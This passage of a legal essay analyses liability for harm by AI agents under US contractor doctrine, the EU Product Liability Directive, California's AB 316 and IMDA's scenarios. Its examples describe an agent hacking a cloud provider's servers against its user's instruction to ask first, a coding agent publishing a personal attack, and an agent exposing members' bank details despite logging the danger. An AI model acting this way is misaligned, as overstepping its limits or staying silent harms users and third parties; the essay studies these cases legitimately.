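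A lower court had dismissed Hencely's claim because it arose from combat activities under military command. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three, holding that Boyle's case protects a contractor only when the government directed it to do what the claimant complains about. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought a trial was likely to call military decisions into question, because Fluor would probably challenge the decision to give Nayeb access to the base.

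Thomas summarised the third condition as a warning about "the dangers the specifications entailed", without mentioning what the contractor knew. That looks like shorthand rather than a new duty to investigate, since no issue in the case depended on the difference.

He also repeated an example from *Boyle* in which the government orders an air conditioner and specifies its cooling capacity but not how to build it. If state law requires a safety feature, the manufacturer can include it and still satisfy the contract, so it has no excuse for leaving it out. An instruction to an agent to "keep salmon sales up" similarly specifies a result but not a method. If the agent extends the use-by dates without being told to, its supplier can't say that the owner ordered the change.

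### New laws in Europe and California

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) updates the EU's rules on defective products. It covers software, including AI systems, and treats their developers as manufacturers. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, it applies to products that reach the market or enter service after December 8, 2026. A correction in May 2026 fixed the day, which was wrong in the original text. Member states have until December 9 to put the directive into national law.

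The directive makes manufacturers liable regardless of fault, and they can't use a contract term to exclude liability to an injured person. Only individuals, such as the guest, can claim under it, not companies. It covers injuries, including psychological harm, and damage to property, but not purely financial losses or damage to property used only for business, so it wouldn't cover the owner's spoiled lettuce.

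Article 11 lists the defences, which the manufacturer has to prove. Under one of them, a component maker escapes liability if the defect in the finished product came from that product's design or from instructions that the product's manufacturer gave it. This is the European counterpart of the defence of building to someone else's design. Suppose a startup builds the labelling agent on a large developer's model and adds a standing instruction never to question a customer's date rule. If the guest sues the developer, the developer can argue that the model was a component and that the startup's instruction caused the defect.

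The startup can't use the same defence against her by pointing to the shop owner's formula, because he is its customer, not the manufacturer of a larger product that contains the agent. The startup would have to argue that its agent wasn't defective because nobody is entitled to expect a labelling agent to overrule its user. That argument seems weak when the label gives smoked fish a shelf life of fourteen weeks, but reasonable when the correct shelf life is seven days and the agent couldn't have known that.

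Unlike the American defence, the Article 11 defence is, on its wording, available to a component maker even if the instruction was obviously dangerous, although ordinary negligence law might still apply. But the component maker must show that the fault lies with another manufacturer, whom the injured person can also sue. The American defence can leave her with no claim except against the customer who wrote the plan.

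In California, a statute called AB 316 takes one excuse away from people and companies who are sued over an AI system they built, changed or used. They can't defend themselves by arguing that the system caused the harm on its own. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, observes that the statute doesn't settle how to divide responsibility between the user and the developer. A defendant can still argue that it took proper care or that someone else was to blame.

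AB 316 matters most when an agent improvises. Yao describes a coding agent that reportedly wrote and published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project in February 2026. The operator had told it, in broad terms, to find bugs, propose fixes and blog, and hadn't read the post before it appeared. The natural excuse for both the operator and the developer is that the AI did it by itself, but a California court would have to disregard that. AB 316 doesn't affect the opposite argument, which the supplier would be making in the salmon case, that its agent showed no independence at all.

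### Alice's agent breaks into a server

IMDA's working group tested both kinds of liability on an imaginary case. Alice uses a personal assistant from Company Y. Her card details and phone number are in a document hosted by a cloud provider, Z. She tells the agent to ask before it does anything sensitive or high-impact, "unless she has given explicit instructions to the contrary". Then she asks it to book a popular class that opens at midnight.

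At midnight Z's service is down for maintenance. The agent hacks into Z's servers to get the document. This prolongs the outage, which costs Z money, and exposes other customers' files, which leads to identity theft. The agent's written reasoning shows that it recognised the step as high-impact and would normally have consulted Alice, but went ahead because she was asleep and the class might fill up.

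Z and the other victims would have trouble at every stage of a negligence claim, starting with showing that the defendant owed them a duty of care. Company Y was well placed to prevent the hack, but the group doubted whether it was closely enough connected to the victims to owe them a duty, since otherwise it might owe one to the whole world. Company Y had also told Alice that users remain responsible for their agents' actions. The group thought this disclaimer might limit the company's duty, though that is easier to justify against Alice, who accepted it, than against victims who never saw it.

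Next, they have to show that somebody was careless. The model developer should have trained the model to follow instructions and avoid illegal acts. Company Y should have tested for this behaviour and given users a way to approve risky steps. The firm that supplied the browser tool probably did nothing wrong, because the tool correctly carried out the agent's clicks. The group would judge Alice as a reasonable non-technical user, who can't be expected to watch a general-purpose assistant all night. Even Z might have to explain why it hadn't guarded against agents. Everyone may well have taken reasonable care, even though the agent broke in.

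Finally, the loss must be of a foreseeable type, though the law doesn't usually require anyone to foresee exactly how it will happen. A company that deploys a trading agent can foresee that it might lose other people's money, even if it can't foresee that the agent will steal it. Harm from hacking a server is harder to foresee when the agent was only asked to book a class. Some members replied that everybody knows agents act unpredictably, so unpredictable harm is foreseeable. Taken literally, this would make every loss foreseeable, and the requirement would exclude nothing.

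Strict liability would avoid most of these arguments. In one version, victims could claim from any of a defined set of parties, such as the developer, the firm that built the agent and the deployer, who would then divide the cost among themselves. In another, a single company with enough money would pay first and recover contributions later. Supporters in the group thought strict liability would compensate victims quickly and encourage better safeguards. Others objected that firms would face open-ended losses, that careful and careless developers would pay alike, and that users would have less reason to be careful. The group discussed compromises such as capping damages or limiting strict liability to high-risk uses, but didn't recommend one.

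### Alice's agent obeys

Now suppose Z's service is working, but Alice's private link has expired. She has told the agent, "If the link fails, make the folder public and open the document from there." The folder belongs to her tennis club and also holds the bank details of 40 members, but she thinks it contains only her own file. The agent makes the folder public and books the class, and thieves use the members' bank details.

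| Issue | The agent hacks Z | The agent follows Alice's instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the harmful step | No person did | Alice |
| Was this type of harm foreseeable? | Arguable | Yes, since publishing a folder exposes its contents |
| Was Alice careless? | Probably not | Perhaps, if she could easily have checked the folder |
| Was Company Y careless? | Depends on how it tested for illegal shortcuts | Depends on whether the agent should have noticed the other files |
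| Company Y's main argument | Nobody could have predicted this | The user prescribed this |

The change makes the case against Alice much stronger. Because the agent did as it was told, a court can attribute its actions to her. She also has a closer connection to the club members than Company Y does, because she has access to their folder.

A safeguard may tell an agent to ask the user before taking sensitive steps unless she has explicitly instructed otherwise. This exception is sensible when she knows what she is asking for, but it leaves her unprotected when her instruction rests on a false belief, which is when a question would be most useful. A better safeguard would require the agent to ask whenever a step could affect other people, even if she had ordered it.

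The model developer's duties change too. Better training to follow instructions might have prevented the harm in the original case, but here the agent caused harm by following its instructions. Whether the developer took enough care therefore depends on how well it trained the model to avoid harming others.

Company Y could borrow the reasoning of § 404, if a Singapore court would accept it, and argue that a contractor needn't evaluate the customer's plan unless the danger is obvious. The danger was obvious if the agent could list the folder's contents and they included 40 people's bank details, but Company Y has a strong defence if the agent could see only Alice's file. A warning would very probably have prevented the loss, because Alice didn't know about the other files and had no reason to want them published. It is therefore easier to prove that the agent's silence contributed to the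 loss than in the case of JMH's props, where Ford might have ignored a stronger protest.

If strict liability required only that Company Y's agent caused the damage, the members could still claim from Company Y without proving any of this. Alice might not have to contribute, because the working group classed her as a user and not a deployer. Company Y would then pay for her mistake unless it could recover from her separately. The worry that users will become careless is more serious here than in the hacking case, where nothing Alice wrote caused the harm. If the rule also required a defect in the agent, the members would again have to argue about whether a sound agent would have noticed the files.

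The EU directive wouldn't help most of them. Stolen money is a purely financial loss, and the directive doesn't cover it.

### Whose knowledge counts

Suppose the agent writes in its log, "This folder has other members' bank details. Alice may not realise," and then publishes the folder anyway. Somebody's knowledge seems to matter here, but an AI agent isn't a person whose knowledge the law recognises.

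The closest decision is *Quoine v B2C2*, the Singapore case about the cryptocurrency trades at 250 times the market rate. The exchange had failed to update some security credentials, so its system lost access to outside market prices. To cancel the trades, the exchange had to show that its counterparty knew about the mistake. Since only programs had been involved at the time of the trades, the majority looked at the state of mind of the counterparty's programmer when he wrote the program, and found no knowledge of any mistake.

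If the majority's approach were applied to Alice's agent, nobody would count as having known anything, because no programmer at Company Y has heard of her tennis club. But the court was dealing with a deterministic program, which always does the same thing with the same inputs, so its programmer had in a sense made the decision in advance. An agent built on a language model can make choices that its programmers never considered, and IMDA notes that companies might use this to disclaim responsibility for outcomes they didn't expect. The case was also about cancelling a contract, not about negligence.

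IMDA objects that the dissenting judge's approach, which relies on what a reasonable trader would have recognised, makes commercial deals less certain. That is a fair concern for traders, who need to know whether a deal is final, but the tennis club's members and the dinner guest haven't made a deal. The dissent's test is also close to the one in § 404, which depends on what a competent contractor would have realised. Under either test, a court can decide the case without finding that anyone knew of the danger, and it can treat the log as evidence that the danger could have been noticed.

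A rule like Boyle's requires a supplier to warn only of dangers it actually knows about. If only its employees' knowledge counted, a supplier of AI agents would almost never have to warn anyone, since no employee reads the folder or the formula. For the rule to have much effect on such suppliers, a court would have to count what the agent recorded as known to the supplier.

The alternative is to treat Alice as knowing about the danger the agent detected, much as the law often treats a human agent's knowledge as the principal's. That could be fair to the club members, since she chose to use the agent and they didn't. But it would be perverse between Alice and Company Y, because it would hold her responsible for a danger that Company Y's product detected and didn't report to her. A court could let the members recover from either of them and then make Company Y bear most of the cost, although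 the liability cap in a typical supplier's terms might stop Alice from recovering her share from Company Y.

Company Y could object that the log is unreliable, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. This is a good objection to using the log to explain why the agent published the folder, but a weaker one to using it to show that the agent had the information it needed to give a warning. A model that writes "other members' bank details" about a folder that contains them has evidently processed the relevant facts, whatever led it to continue.

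Hindsight is a bigger difficulty. An agent may record hundreds of passing doubts in a day, and after an accident a claimant's lawyer will find the one that came true. A line that identifies the danger and the people at risk should count as knowledge, but a general one such as "instructions may contain errors" shouldn't. In the salmon case, "fourteen weeks seems long" is in between, and a court would probably want to know whether the agent had the correct shelf life in front of it.

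Treating logs as evidence also gives suppliers a reason not to keep them. Yao proposes a standard of care for agents that includes keeping a reliable log, so that a missing log would count against the supplier. A supplier would then do best to sell an agent that tells the owner about its doubts as well as recording them, since a log that shows a clear warning is good evidence for the supplier if the owner goes ahead. The log is less useful against a claim by the guest in hospital, who can ask why the agent printed the label after writing that it was unsafe.
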